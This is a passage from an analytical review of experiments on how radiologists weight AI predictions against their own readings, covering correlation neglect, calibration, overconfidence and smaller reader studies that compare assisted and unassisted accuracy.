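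The proof requires d to be exactly 1. The same proposition states that AI assistance can do harm if d has any other value, even when the reader allows correctly for the overlap. If d is 0.88 and the threshold for follow-up is one third, a radiologist whose own reading is 32% and who sees a prediction with no new evidence will end up at 34% and order a follow-up that the evidence does not justify. Agarwal and colleagues consider 0.88 close enough to 1 for the theory to be a good guide. This is reasonable for yes-or-no decisions, since in this example only radiologists whose own reading is between about 31% and 33% would change their decision by mistake.

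According to the second proposition, neglecting the overlap can do harm for any positive values of the two weights. The proof uses a case in which the AI's prediction looks strong by itself but adds almost nothing to what the radiologist has already seen. A radiologist who neglects the overlap then crosses the threshold, when combining the evidence correctly would have kept them below it. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

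Giving the AI a low weight limits this harm. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Amin and colleagues to people who both ignore the overlap and discount the AI. In its main model, where the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, using the AI can make such a person less accurate overall only if they already have more than a share 1 − b/2 of the AI's information, where b is the weight they give the AI. This threshold is 50% at full weight and 87% at a weight of 0.26. Even above the 87% threshold, accuracy falls only if the AI is much weaker than the person.

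The two errors can therefore partly offset each other, and persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would not necessarily help. In Kong and colleagues' model, people who trust the AI more make better use of it when it is strong, but double counting also harms their decisions more when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they already know.

### A worked example

The patients and numbers in this example are invented, except for the weights. A finding is present in 15% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a film, thinks it is probably an old scar, and puts the probability of the finding at 10%. The AI then returns a prediction, and 30% of all patients who receive that prediction have the finding.

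If the radiologist ignores the overlap, this prediction looks like evidence for the finding, because 30% is twice the base rate. Its likelihood ratio is 2.4, which has a natural logarithm of 0.89. With a weight of 0.26, it adds 0.23 to the radiologist's own log-odds of −2.20. The result is −1.97, a probability of about 12%.

The correct probability depends on what the AI usually predicts for films that look like this one to the radiologist. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients with such films have the finding, and that the AI makes this same prediction for 57 of the 100, including 4 with the finding, and a higher one for the other 6 who have it. The probability that a patient with this prediction has the finding is then 4 in 57, or 7%. Most films with a faint shadow get a prediction at this level, and the AI's prediction would probably have been higher if the shadow were a sign of disease.

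The 7% is compatible with the overall frequency of 30%. Of 100 patients with the same AI prediction, 57 may have films like this one, and 4 of them (7%) have the finding. The other 43 may have films that look more suspicious to the radiologist, and 26 of them have the finding. In total, 30 of the 100 patients have it.

The radiologist should have lowered their estimate from 10% to 7% but instead raised it to 12%. If they had given the AI's prediction full weight and ignored its overlap with their own reading, they would have raised their estimate to 21%.

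These figures use a d of 1. With the fitted value of 0.88, the radiologist ends at about 15%, and slightly more than half of the increase in log-odds comes from d. In the preferred account, both double counting and a general drift toward 50% can produce the increases seen in the experiment. The other two accounts also allow for such a drift, but their estimates of d were 1.00 and 1.02, so neither includes one.

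### Cases where the AI's evidence points the wrong way

Agarwal and colleagues checked how often the harmful cases occur by calculating both likelihood ratios, the correct one and the one that ignores the overlap, for every unassisted reading. If radiologists neglect the overlap, comparing the two ratios should predict whether seeing the AI helps them. They should benefit when both ratios point in the same direction and the one that ignores the overlap is no stronger than the correct one. They should do worse when the ratios point in opposite directions. When both point in the same direction but the one that ignores the overlap is stronger, radiologists may overshoot, and the theory makes no firm prediction.

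The table shows the change in error, measured as distance from the reference answer, when radiologists saw the AI's prediction. Negative numbers are improvements, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Ratio that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Observed | Preferred account | Underweighting only | Correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 (0.012) | −0.018 | −0.143 | −0.208 |
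| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 (0.004) | +0.001 | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (0.009) | +0.023 | −0.060 | −0.085 |

In 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction, and the radiologists did get worse in these readings. If they had underweighted the AI's prediction but not neglected the overlap, they should have improved. The preferred account correctly predicts the direction of the change in all three groups, but it predicts the size poorly. It predicts only about a fifth of the improvement in the first group. In the second group, which contains more than half of all readings, it predicts almost no change, but the error rose by 0.032.

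Part of the mismatch may come from regression to the mean, because the researchers used the unassisted reading both to group the cases and as the baseline for measuring change. A reading that is far off partly by chance needs a large correction, so it tends to fall in the first group.

The groups also depend on how well calibrated the radiologists' own probabilities were. The researchers calculate the correct ratio as the step from the radiologist's reported probability to the frequency that the trees predict. Suppose a radiologist reports 40% for findings that are present only 20% of the time, and the AI's prediction raises the true frequency to 25%. The AI's evidence favours the finding, but the calculated step is downward, from 40% to 25%, so the case falls in the wrong-direction group. When the researchers recalibrate the radiologists' readings first, the weights change considerably,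 but the first account still fits best.

For the same reason, the last column of the table overstates the potential benefit of the AI's predictions. Averaged over the three groups, combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own reading correctly would have reduced the error by about 0.08, roughly a third. Some of that reduction would have come from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities, which were too high on average.

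### Whether the radiologists thought the AI was redundant

Radiologists who neglect signal dependence overlook the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading of the same image, so they count shared evidence as new. This estimated error is close to the opposite of dismissing the AI as redundant, which means assuming too much overlap and responding too little. If the radiologists had thought the AI's prediction wholly redundant, they would have left their own probabilities unchanged, and b would be close to 0. The estimate of b is 0.26, many standard errors above 0.

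A milder version of the belief is harder to exclude. Radiologists may have thought that the AI mostly repeated what they knew and discounted it for that reason. In the model of Kong and colleagues, the correct weights are

weight on the AI = (1 − λ) / (1 − rλ²)

weight on one's own reading = (1 − rλ) / (1 − rλ²)

where λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has, and r is the strength of the AI's evidence relative to the person's. The weight on the AI falls as the overlap grows, and reaches 0 when a better-informed person already has everything the AI has. With λ at 0.84 and r at 0.55, the formulas give 0.26 and 0.88, the same pair of weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. The match is only an illustration, because the model assumes that the finding is as likely to be present as absent. But it shows that a low b can come from a deliberate discount for overlap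 as well as from simple distrust.

The accounts that Agarwal and colleagues rejected assume that radiologists know how the AI's prediction relates to their own reading in each kind of case. They do not cover a radiologist who has only a rough idea that the AI tends to repeat their reading, and who therefore discounts its prediction by the same amount in every case. This uniform discount would appear in the first account as a low b.

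There are two reasons to doubt that this is the main explanation. First, an r of 0.55 means that the AI's evidence is little more than half as strong as the radiologist's own, but the instructions described the AI as performing at or near expert level, and few participants considered it inaccurate. Second, people also give AI too little weight when there is little overlap to discount. Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, a dataset of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from one of two language models. The workers already had only about 7% of the information in the answers from the stronger model, GPT-4o, and 13% of the information in those from the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, yet they gave the AI only 0.285 of the correct weight.

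ChatBench also shows how an experiment could separate distrust from beliefs about overlap. When one of two AIs repeats much more of what a person already knows, the person gives it less weight if they allow for the overlap, and weights both AIs equally if they ignore it. The workers' answers showed that they did not ignore the overlap completely, but the overlap was too small to measure how far they allowed for it. Kong and colleagues suggest that the X-ray experiment could be analyzed in the same way. That experiment had only one AI, so the variation in overlap would have to come from elsewhere, such as from findings on which the AI and the radiologists overlap to different degrees.

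An average weight can also hide very different responses. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people guessed from photographs how likely someone was to be over 21, and then saw an AI's recommendation. They left 78.6% of their guesses unchanged. They hardly moved when the AI agreed with a confident guess, but when it contradicted a guess of 10% or less, their average guess rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. They treated agreement as if it added no information, which resembles a belief in redundancy, yet responded strongly to disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues estimated separate weights for each radiologist and found that they varied but centred near the pooled values. This makes it less likely that a large group ignored the AI altogether, but each radiologist may still have ignored it on some films and followed it on others.

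### Taking the higher of the two numbers

Radiologists might also have revised their probabilities upward but not downward, perhaps because they feared liability for missing a disease. In the simplest version, they would report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. This would explain why predictions in the middle of the scale led them to report higher probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues reject this rule because it can never lower a radiologist's probability. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists did lower their probabilities on average, and AI assistance helped them most clearly in these cases. The account in which radiologists give the AI's prediction little weight (a low b) and neglect its overlap with their own information fits better.

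This does not rule out a weaker asymmetry, in which radiologists respond to high predictions more readily than to low ones. Grether's equation, in the form used here, gives evidence for and against a finding the same weight. It also has no term for a general increase in caution when an AI is present. A d below 1 pulls low probabilities upward, and most of the radiologists' probabilities were below 50%, so it could capture some of that caution.

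### How firm the estimates are

The researchers preregistered the experiment, but not the estimation of these accounts or the tests between them. They also changed the analysis between versions. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the first version compared the preferred account with 11 others, whereas the current one presents three. The November 2025 and August 2026 versions use different machine-learning methods, but both conclude that radiologists underweight the AI and neglect the overlap. This is some reassurance that the conclusion does not depend on one technical choice.

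A more basic problem is that Grether's equation may not describe how people respond to evidence. In the equation, a given piece of evidence always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, which changes the probability a lot near 50% and only a little near 0% or 100%. With d at 1 and b at 0.26, the AI prediction from the worked example would move a radiologist from 50% to 56%, but only from 5% to 6%. Participants in the age-guessing experiment instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted an extreme opinion. Two rules that pull a person's probability part of the way toward a fixed point predicted their answers better than Grether's equation did.

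*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also includes a brief re-analysis of the radiologists' data, which suggests a similar pattern when the AI's prediction was above 66% or below 33%. The comparison is inexact because the radiologists saw a probability and the age-guessers saw only a verdict. Agarwal and colleagues tested a more flexible version of their equation, with squared terms, and found that it put the boundary between follow-up and no follow-up in nearly the same place. The equation may therefore describe decisions well even if it is wrong about how very low and very high probabilities move. In that case, 0.26 is best understood as an average over many kinds of response, not as a constant that a radiologist applies to every film.

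### Faulty reasoning or mistaken beliefs

Agarwal and colleagues take no position on why the radiologists' weights differ from the correct ones. The radiologists may have known how the AI behaves and combined the evidence badly, or they may have reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI. For example, someone who believes that a neural network responds to patterns no human can see has good reason to treat its prediction as independent of their own reading.

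Radiologists who misinterpret the AI's probabilities can appear to be neglecting the overlap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base rate is 15% and the AI shows 25% for findings that are present in 12% of cases. A radiologist whose own estimate is 10%, and who takes the 25% literally but otherwise reasons correctly, will raise their estimate to 17%. The true frequency of 12% is below the base rate, so even a radiologist who treated the AI as independent should have lowered their estimate, to about 8%. The first radiologist moves in the wrong direction only because they took the 25% literally. CheXpert's probabilities were probably too high, so this mistake may have caused some of the harmful updates in the experiment.

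The two explanations call for different remedies. Better information about the AI could correct mistaken beliefs about it, but would do little for people who combine evidence badly. In the age-guessing experiment, half the participants were told that the AI was right 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. They revised their guesses in much the same way as participants who were not told this. This is only weak evidence of faulty reasoning, because the information barely changed participants' beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy. Their average estimate was 68% with the information and 67% without it.

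To allow for the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading, radiologists would have to know how often the AI gives a certain prediction among films that look a certain way to them, separately for patients with and without the finding. Overall accuracy does not provide this information, and the accuracy charts in the X-ray experiment did not include it.

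## Whether overconfidence explains the neglect

A radiologist who is too sure of their own reading adjusts it too little in response to the AI's prediction. Overconfidence could therefore explain why Agarwal and colleagues estimated a weight of only 0.26 on the AI's evidence, against 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading. But "overconfidence" can refer to two different mistakes, and only one would lower the weight on the AI.

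A radiologist can state probabilities that are too extreme. Suppose they give a 5% probability to findings that are present in 15% of cases, and the AI then returns a result that is six times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. The correct updated probability is 51%, but the radiologist, starting from 5%, arrives at 24%. If their threshold for ordering follow-up is one third, they will not order it, even though they gave the AI's prediction its full weight. An analyst who takes the 5% at face value will find nothing wrong with how the radiologist used the prediction.

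A radiologist can also overrate their own skill compared with the AI's. If they think the AI is weaker than it is, they may treat a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 6 as if the ratio were 2, which lowers the estimated weight they give the AI. Most of the evidence on the 227 radiologists concerns the probabilities they stated, not how they rated themselves against the AI.

### Measuring ability and calibration

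Martin re-analysed the public data from the experiment to test whether radiologists with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gain more from AI. The approach comes from *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026), which Martin co-wrote. In that paper's experiment, people recruited through the online platform Prolific estimated from photographs how likely someone was to be over 21, some with an AI's help and some without. The researchers used one set of photographs to measure each person's ability and confidence, and another to measure how well they did with or without the AI. People with lower ability benefited more. Among people of equal ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy benefited more.

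For the X-rays, Martin measured radiologists' ability and calibration from their yes-or-no answers, using the 50% threshold. Ability is the share of correct answers without the AI. Confidence is the probability a radiologist gave to the answer they chose, so reports of 90% and 10% both express 90% confidence. Calibration is the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, with a minus sign so that higher is better. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time scores −5 points whether their average confidence is 95% or 85%.

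Using the same reading to measure both a radiologist's ability and their gain from AI would create a false link through regression to the mean, because one badly misread film lowers measured ability and makes the AI appear to help more. Martin therefore calculated each radiologist's traits separately for every patient, using only the radiologist's unassisted readings of the other patients. Caplin and colleagues could set aside whole blocks of photographs to measure traits, but each radiologist in the X-ray experiment read only 30 to 60 patients' films without AI.

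This produced 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs. In the washout and second-look designs, the gain is the difference between a radiologist's assisted and unassisted accuracy on the same patient. In the no-repeat design, no radiologist read the same patient both ways, so Martin compared each radiologist's unassisted accuracy on one patient with their average assisted accuracy on others.

### Which radiologists gained more

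The table shows how much the gain changed, in percentage points, when a trait was one standard deviation higher.

| Traits in the model | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | 0.493 (p = 0.026) |

Among equally accurate radiologists, those with calibration one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more from the AI, nearly as much as the average gain of 0.52 points. At equal calibration, more accurate radiologists gained less, probably because they made fewer mistakes that the AI could correct.

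Calibration alone predicts nothing because well-calibrated radiologists are usually also more accurate and so have less to gain, and the two associations cancel. The coefficients in the table imply that a radiologist who is one standard deviation more accurate is also about 0.7 standard deviations better calibrated: (0.685 − 0.339) / 0.493 ≈ 0.7. Some of this relationship arises because accuracy is used to calculate calibration.

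Agarwal and colleagues cite the re-analysis as showing that better-calibrated beliefs predict larger gains, but this is true only among radiologists of similar accuracy. A hospital that chose its AI users by calibration alone would do no better than one that chose them by experience, which Yu and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide.

### How accuracy can rise while the error stays the same

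The gain of 0.52 points seems to conflict with the result that the AI did not reduce the radiologists' error, although the two analyses used almost the same readings. Martin used 15 findings, and Agarwal and colleagues pooled 13 of them, leaving out the overall judgement "abnormal" and the presence of medical devices.

The difference comes from the scoring. Suppose a radiologist would have reported 55% for an absent finding but reports 45% after seeing the AI's prediction. The answer changes from wrong to right, but the error falls by only 0.10. With one extra correct answer per 190 or so readings, that averages about 0.0005 per reading. If the probabilities in the other 189 readings rise by an average of a tenth of a percentage point, the total error increases, because nearly all of those findings are absent.

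### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Martin's calibration score treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it does not directly test whether overconfident radiologists gain less. When Martin instead used the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy), a one-standard-deviation increase in net confidence was associated with a 0.343-point smaller gain (p = 0.121). The overconfidence hypothesis predicts this direction, but the confidence interval (−0.778 to 0.091) includes zero.

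The radiologists were probably overconfident as a group. With the clinical history but without the AI, their yes-or-no answers on the 13 findings matched the panel 91.4% of the time, and their probabilities were off by 0.083 on average. If every answer had been right, that error would imply an average confidence of 91.7%. Their actual confidence was higher because some answers were wrong, and a wrong answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.80 to the total error, while a right one adds only 0.20. If they were 80% confident in their mistakes on average, their overall confidence was about 97%, compared with 91.4% accuracy. *Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review written for radiology training, also concludes that overconfidence is more common than underconfidence, particularly among less competent people.

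Some of the 227 must nevertheless have been underconfident. If all of them had been overconfident, the signed and unsigned scores would contain the same information and have the same p-value.

Both scores compare only two averages, so a radiologist who is overconfident on hard films and underconfident on easy ones can still score perfectly. Expected calibration error, a stricter measure, avoids this by sorting the stated probabilities into ten ranges and comparing each range with how often the findings in it were present. On this measure, better calibration went with 0.363 points more gain (p = 0.238), which is again too uncertain to count as a clear association.

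The main association is also weaker in many of the smaller samples. The table shows how much the gain differs when calibration is one standard deviation better and accuracy is the same.

| Sample or reference standard | Difference in gain | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 227 radiologists | 0.493 | 0.026 |
| No-repeat design | 0.481 | 0.174 |
| Washout design | 0.153 | 0.302 |
| Second-look design | 0.812 | 0.009 |
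| Readings without the clinical history | 0.636 | 0.063 |
| Readings with the clinical history | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| All, with other participants as the reference | 0.671 | 0.001 |

The estimates are all positive, though those from smaller samples are less certain. The association is strongest in the second-look design, where radiologists got the AI's prediction and a second look at the film together. Without that design, the estimate falls to 0.393 (p = 0.132), so some of the association may reflect which radiologists make good use of a second look. Martin did not preregister the analysis.

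### A larger gain does not require more weight on the AI

Even a firm association would not show how calibration helps, because the outcome is the gain in accuracy, not the weight given to the AI. Two radiologists can give the AI's prediction the same weight and still gain different amounts of accuracy. Suppose a finding is present, but one radiologist puts its probability at 20% and the other at 5%, and the AI's prediction leads both to multiply their odds by 5. The first goes to 56% and gets the answer right. The second, who was more confident that the finding was absent, goes to 21% and still gets it wrong, despite neglecting the AI no more than the first.

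The association also does not establish causation. Careful radiologists may both judge their own accuracy better and study the AI's output more closely, in which case making someone less confident would not by itself help them use the AI. Comparing each radiologist's overconfidence with the weight they gave the AI would test the hypothesis more directly. The individual weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would allow this, but only for the 68 radiologists with paired readings.

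### Recalibrating the radiologists' own readings

In their main estimates, Agarwal and colleagues used the probability a radiologist reported without the AI as the term for the radiologist's own reading in Grether's equation. If radiologists are miscalibrated, that term should instead be the actual frequency of the finding among cases they read that way. In an appendix, the researchers therefore repeated the estimation with recalibrated reports in this term, leaving the probabilities reported with the AI unchanged.

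In the table, b is again the weight on the AI's evidence and d the weight on the radiologist's own reading.

| Account | b and d, reports unchanged | b and d, own reading recalibrated | J-statistic after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap | 0.26 and 0.88 | 0.60 and 0.64 | 93.22 |
| Allows for the overlap on the same finding | 0.25 and 1.00 | 0.15 and 0.90 | 551.42 |
| Allows for the overlap and uses other findings | 0.53 and 1.02 | 1.10 and 0.89 | 419.87 |

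In the best-fitting account, where radiologists ignore the overlap, the AI's weight rises from 30% to 94% of the weight on their own reading, so most of the relative neglect disappears. The radiologists now seem to count all evidence, including their own, at about 60% of its strength. When the account allows for the overlap and uses other findings, the AI even gets more weight than their own reading. But the neglect gets worse when the account allows for the overlap only on the same finding.

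Agarwal and colleagues call their results robust to recalibration. Recalibration preserves the ranking of the three accounts, and so the conclusion that radiologists ignore the overlap, but it changes the size of the neglect.

The recalibrated figures don't support overconfidence as the explanation either, because d is below 1 in all three accounts. Radiologists who trusted their own readings too much would stay close to probabilities more extreme than those readings justified, which would make d larger than 1.

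But there are also good reasons to distrust the recalibrated weights. A radiologist might never look at the AI's prediction and report 70% both with and without it, for a finding that is present in 40% of such cases. Recalibration changes their unassisted report to 40%, so the assisted report of 70% looks like a large increase. Because the AI's predictions also tend to be high for films that look suspicious, the equation would attribute the increase to the AI, and the radiologist would appear to give it considerable weight.

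Low probabilities distort d in a similar way. A radiologist who reports 30% both with and without AI for findings that are present in 15% of cases has log-odds of −0.85 in the assisted report and −1.73 in the recalibrated reading. They seem to give their own reading half its proper weight, although they did not change their mind. The equation has no constant term to absorb a general tendency to report probabilities that are too high, which these radiologists had on the two main findings.

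The J-statistic of the best account rises from 3.25 to 93.22, and this poor fit suggests that such distortions matter. The two values are only roughly comparable because the researchers recalculated the weighting of the data, but one would expect a large J-statistic if the mismatch between the two reports left errors related to the AI's prediction.

The result may also depend on how the researchers recalibrated. They describe two methods but do not specify which one they used here. One fits a separate curve for each radiologist and finding, which can correct an individual's overconfidence, and the other fits a single curve for everyone, which corrects only the average. A fairer test of whether miscalibration explains the neglect would convert both the assisted and unassisted reports with one scale, fitted only on unassisted readings. Until someone does this, the weight of 0.26 is best taken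 to measure how far radiologists moved from the probability they had stated. It is less certain how far they should have moved, given how informative their own readings were.

### Confidence on difficult X-rays

Research without AI shows why confidence is a poor guide to when a second opinion is needed. A Hebrew news report, *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"; Gueta, 2026), describes an experiment that researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital published in *Radiology*. They asked 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, to judge whether 48 bone X-rays of varying difficulty showed a tumour or healthy bone. On the hardest images, participants were right about 37% of the time but were about 80% confident.

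Guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers, so these images were misleading, not just unclear. A clinician who asks for help only when unsure would not have asked on many of them. However, the figures combine radiologists with clinicians who read fewer X-rays, so the radiologists may have done better. The images also showed bones rather than chests.

High confidence can also make people less willing to revise an opinion. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites research in which dermatologists changed their minds less often about whether a skin lesion was malignant when they were more confident. Sticking with a diagnosis is sensible if the confidence is justified, but it can leave mistakes uncorrected on images like the hard bone X-rays.

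In the age-guessing experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people who had given a probability of 10% or less changed their estimates a lot when the AI contradicted them. If their extreme answers had reflected real conviction, overconfidence should have made them change little. But some may have chosen a low number without much thought and been easy to persuade.

### Discounting information from others

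People may also give an AI too little weight without being overconfident, because the information is not their own. In *Not Learning from Others* (2022), Conlon, Mani and colleagues studied how people discount information from others. The researchers knew the joint distribution of the signals they supplied, so, unlike Agarwal and colleagues with the X-rays, they did not have to estimate the correct response from the data. Agarwal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that decision-makers generally respond too little to new information.

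If radiologists treat an AI as they would another person, they could give its prediction little weight even if they know exactly how accurate their own readings are. Training them to be less confident would then do little to correct the problem. An experiment could separate this explanation from overconfidence by showing radiologists the same probability twice, labelled once as the AI's and once as their own earlier reading of the film. Overconfidence about the film would limit their response to both, while discounting outside information would reduce only their response to the AI.

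## Smaller experiments that compared AI alone with assisted readers

In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the AI outscored 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not reduce their average error. Several smaller reader studies show how far this holds for other diseases, other AI systems and less specialised readers. Each reports how well people did without the AI, how well they did with it, and how well the AI did alone. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the gap to the AI the assistance closed:

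share of the gap = (assisted score − unassisted score) / (AI's score − unassisted score)

If readers score 60% without the AI and 70% with it, and the AI alone scores 80%, assistance closed half the gap between the readers and the AI. At 100%, assisted readers match the AI. Readers who have information the AI lacks can exceed 100%.

### A quarter of the gap in tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is hard to diagnose in patients with HIV, because their chest X-rays often look atypical or normal and many cannot cough up sputum for a laboratory test. In *CheXaid*, Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) built an AI for this task and tested it with 13 physicians in South Africa, including general practitioners and hospital doctors. Each physician diagnosed 114 patients, a random half of them with the AI's help. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 41% of the patients.

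This AI used the X-ray and clinical data, including temperature, haemoglobin and white blood cell count. The physicians saw the same data. In assisted readings, they also saw a map of suspicious regions and the AI's estimate, given as one of five categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

The physicians' accuracy rose from 60% to 65% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 79% on the cases they read with it. Assistance closed 26% of the 19-point gap between the unaided physicians and the AI. Each physician read 57 cases with the AI, so the gain was about three more correct diagnoses per physician, and copying the AI's answer every time would have added another eight.

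The AI was better than the physicians only at recognising patients who did not have tuberculosis. It correctly cleared 87% of these patients (its specificity), while the physicians' specificity rose from 52% to 61% with the AI's help. The physicians' sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom they identified, rose from 70% to 73%, compared with 67% for the AI. The physicians diagnosed tuberculosis too often, and their main failure in using the AI was that they did not withdraw enough of these false positives. This may have been partly deliberate. Untreated tuberculosis often kills patients with HIV, and a physician who considers a missed case much worse than an unnecessary treatment will accept some loss of accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally.

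Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the physicians mistrusted the AI or were overconfident. They also suggest that the display may have contributed, because its middle category, "possible", covered everything from 40 to 60% and didn't show whether the AI's estimate was above or below 50%. Lack of practice is a less likely reason, because before the test the physicians reviewed up to 104 other cases with the AI's output and saw the true diagnosis immediately after each one.

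Physicians at a different hospital would have had some reason to mistrust the AI. The patients came from two earlier research projects. When the researchers trained the AI on one group and tested it on the other, its accuracy was only 67% or 60%, depending on which group it was trained on, although it also had fewer patients to learn from. Without the clinical data, its accuracy was 61%, about the same as that of the unassisted physicians.

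### Fewer false alarms but no more cases found

In ileocolic intussusception, part of a small child's bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. Ultrasound detects this reliably, but many hospitals don't offer it around the clock. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that uses ordinary abdominal X-rays to pick out the children who need an ultrasound. A first-year resident, a second-year resident and a pediatric radiologist with more than ten years of experience read the X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition according to ultrasound. Six months later, they read the same X-rays again with the AI's scores and heat maps.

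| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

Without the AI, the average radiologist found about 24 of the 49 cases and raised about 25 false alarms. With it, the average radiologist found 23 cases and raised 8 false alarms. The AI alone found 40 cases and raised 20 false alarms. Assisted radiologists therefore missed an average of at least 17 children whom the AI had correctly classified as having the condition.

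This pattern would arise if the radiologists used the AI only to rule out intussusception. A radiologist who reports it only when both they and the AI suspect it will raise fewer false alarms, but won't catch any cases they would have missed alone. The first-year resident's results fit this rule closely. Without the AI, the resident had a sensitivity of 59.2% and a specificity of 55.0%. If the resident's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, the rule would change these figures to 48% and 92%. The actual figures with AI were 51.0% and 92.7%. The other two radiologists cannot have followed the rule strictly, because their sensitivity would have fallen far more than it did.

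The scale of the AI's scores may have contributed. Lee and colleagues counted a score above about 0.30 as positive when they measured the AI's performance, but the radiologists saw the score for intussusception next to the score for its absence. If a patient with intussusception scored 0.35 for and 0.65 against, for example, a radiologist could easily find the result reassuring, even though the researchers would have counted it as a correct positive.

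Most of the average gain in specificity came from the first-year resident, who improved by 37.6 percentage points, while the other two readers improved by about 5 points each. Every assisted reading took place six months after the unassisted one, so some of the resident's improvement may have come from the extra training in between.

It is uncertain how much of the gap between the radiologists and the AI was closed by assistance in Lee and colleagues' study. The radiologists' reported overall AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.792, against 0.862 for the AI, which would mean that assistance closed 68% of the gap. But 0.792 is higher than any of the three assisted radiologists scored individually, probably because it pools their answers. The average of their individual scores rose from 0.634 to 0.703, which is 30% of the gap. This comparison puts the radiologists at a slight disadvantage, because they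 gave yes-or-no answers while the AI's AUROC uses its full range of scores. When the AI is scored on its own yes-or-no answers, its AUROC is 0.817 and the share becomes 38%.

### Larger shares in other studies

By contrast, readers in a chest X-ray study used AI to find more abnormalities. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* (Ajmera, Onkar and colleagues, 2023), three readers with 2, 3 and 11 years of experience looked for abnormalities of the lungs, their lining and the heart on 4,476 X-rays. When the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, the readers' sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 85.1%, close to the AI's 88.4%. Their specificity, already higher than the AI's, did not change significantly.

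One possible reason for the difference from the bowel study is that readers can check the AI's findings more easily on chest X-rays. A box on a chest X-ray often marks a shadow that a reader will recognise once they look at it. Intussusception can remain hard to see on an X-ray even for someone who knows it is there, so a radiologist who checks the AI's warning may find nothing to support it.

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study, with 61 readers from 17 countries and scans of 360 men. Each reader assessed 60 scans both with and without the AI. They read half of the scans first with the AI and the other half first without it, so practice could not favour either condition. The readers' AUROC rose from 0.882 without the AI to 0.916 with it, while the AI alone scored 0.947.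 AUROC rose by 0.053 for less experienced readers and by 0.018 for experts.

In two-thirds of the assessments, the reader assigned the same risk category with the AI as without it. The AI's score, from 1 to 10, ranked each man against a comparison group rather than giving a probability. Each score covered a tenth of the group, so a 6 placed a man just above the middle. At a score of 6, readers put 29% of assessments in the "unclear" category with the AI and 24% without it. Twilt and colleagues interpret the shift at middle scores as increased suspicion of cancer. The radiologists in the main experiment also became more suspicious when the AI's prediction was in the middle of the scale, although the prostate study does not show whether the extra suspicion was mistaken.

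Two further studies used chest X-rays. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, gave 12 physicians the X-rays of 230 randomly chosen outpatients and based the reference standard mainly on CT scans. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, tested six groups of three readers on 125 X-rays, 52 of which showed a pneumothorax.

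| Diagnosis and readers | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, 13 physicians | Accuracy | 60% | 65% | 79% | 26% |
| Intussusception, 3 radiologists | Average of individual AUROCs | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.862 | 30% |
| Pneumothorax, 3 radiologists | AUROC | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 44% |
| Prostate cancer, 61 readers | AUROC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 52% |
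| Chest abnormalities, 3 readers | AUROC | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.912 | 53% |
| Chest abnormalities, 12 physicians | AUROC | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.901 | 63% |

The share of the gap that readers close varies less with experience than their gain does. In the pneumothorax study, junior radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) improved from 0.607 to 0.837, nine times the gain of the qualified radiologists. The junior radiographers closed 64% of their gap, and the radiologists closed 44%. The other four groups closed between 31% and 48%.

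AI assistance improved the average score in all six studies but did not change the average error in the main experiment. Part of this difference comes from how performance was scored, since Yu and colleagues also found gains in AUROC among the better radiologists in the main experiment. Gains are also common in the wider literature. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87% with AI, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

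### Assisted readers who did as well as the AI or better

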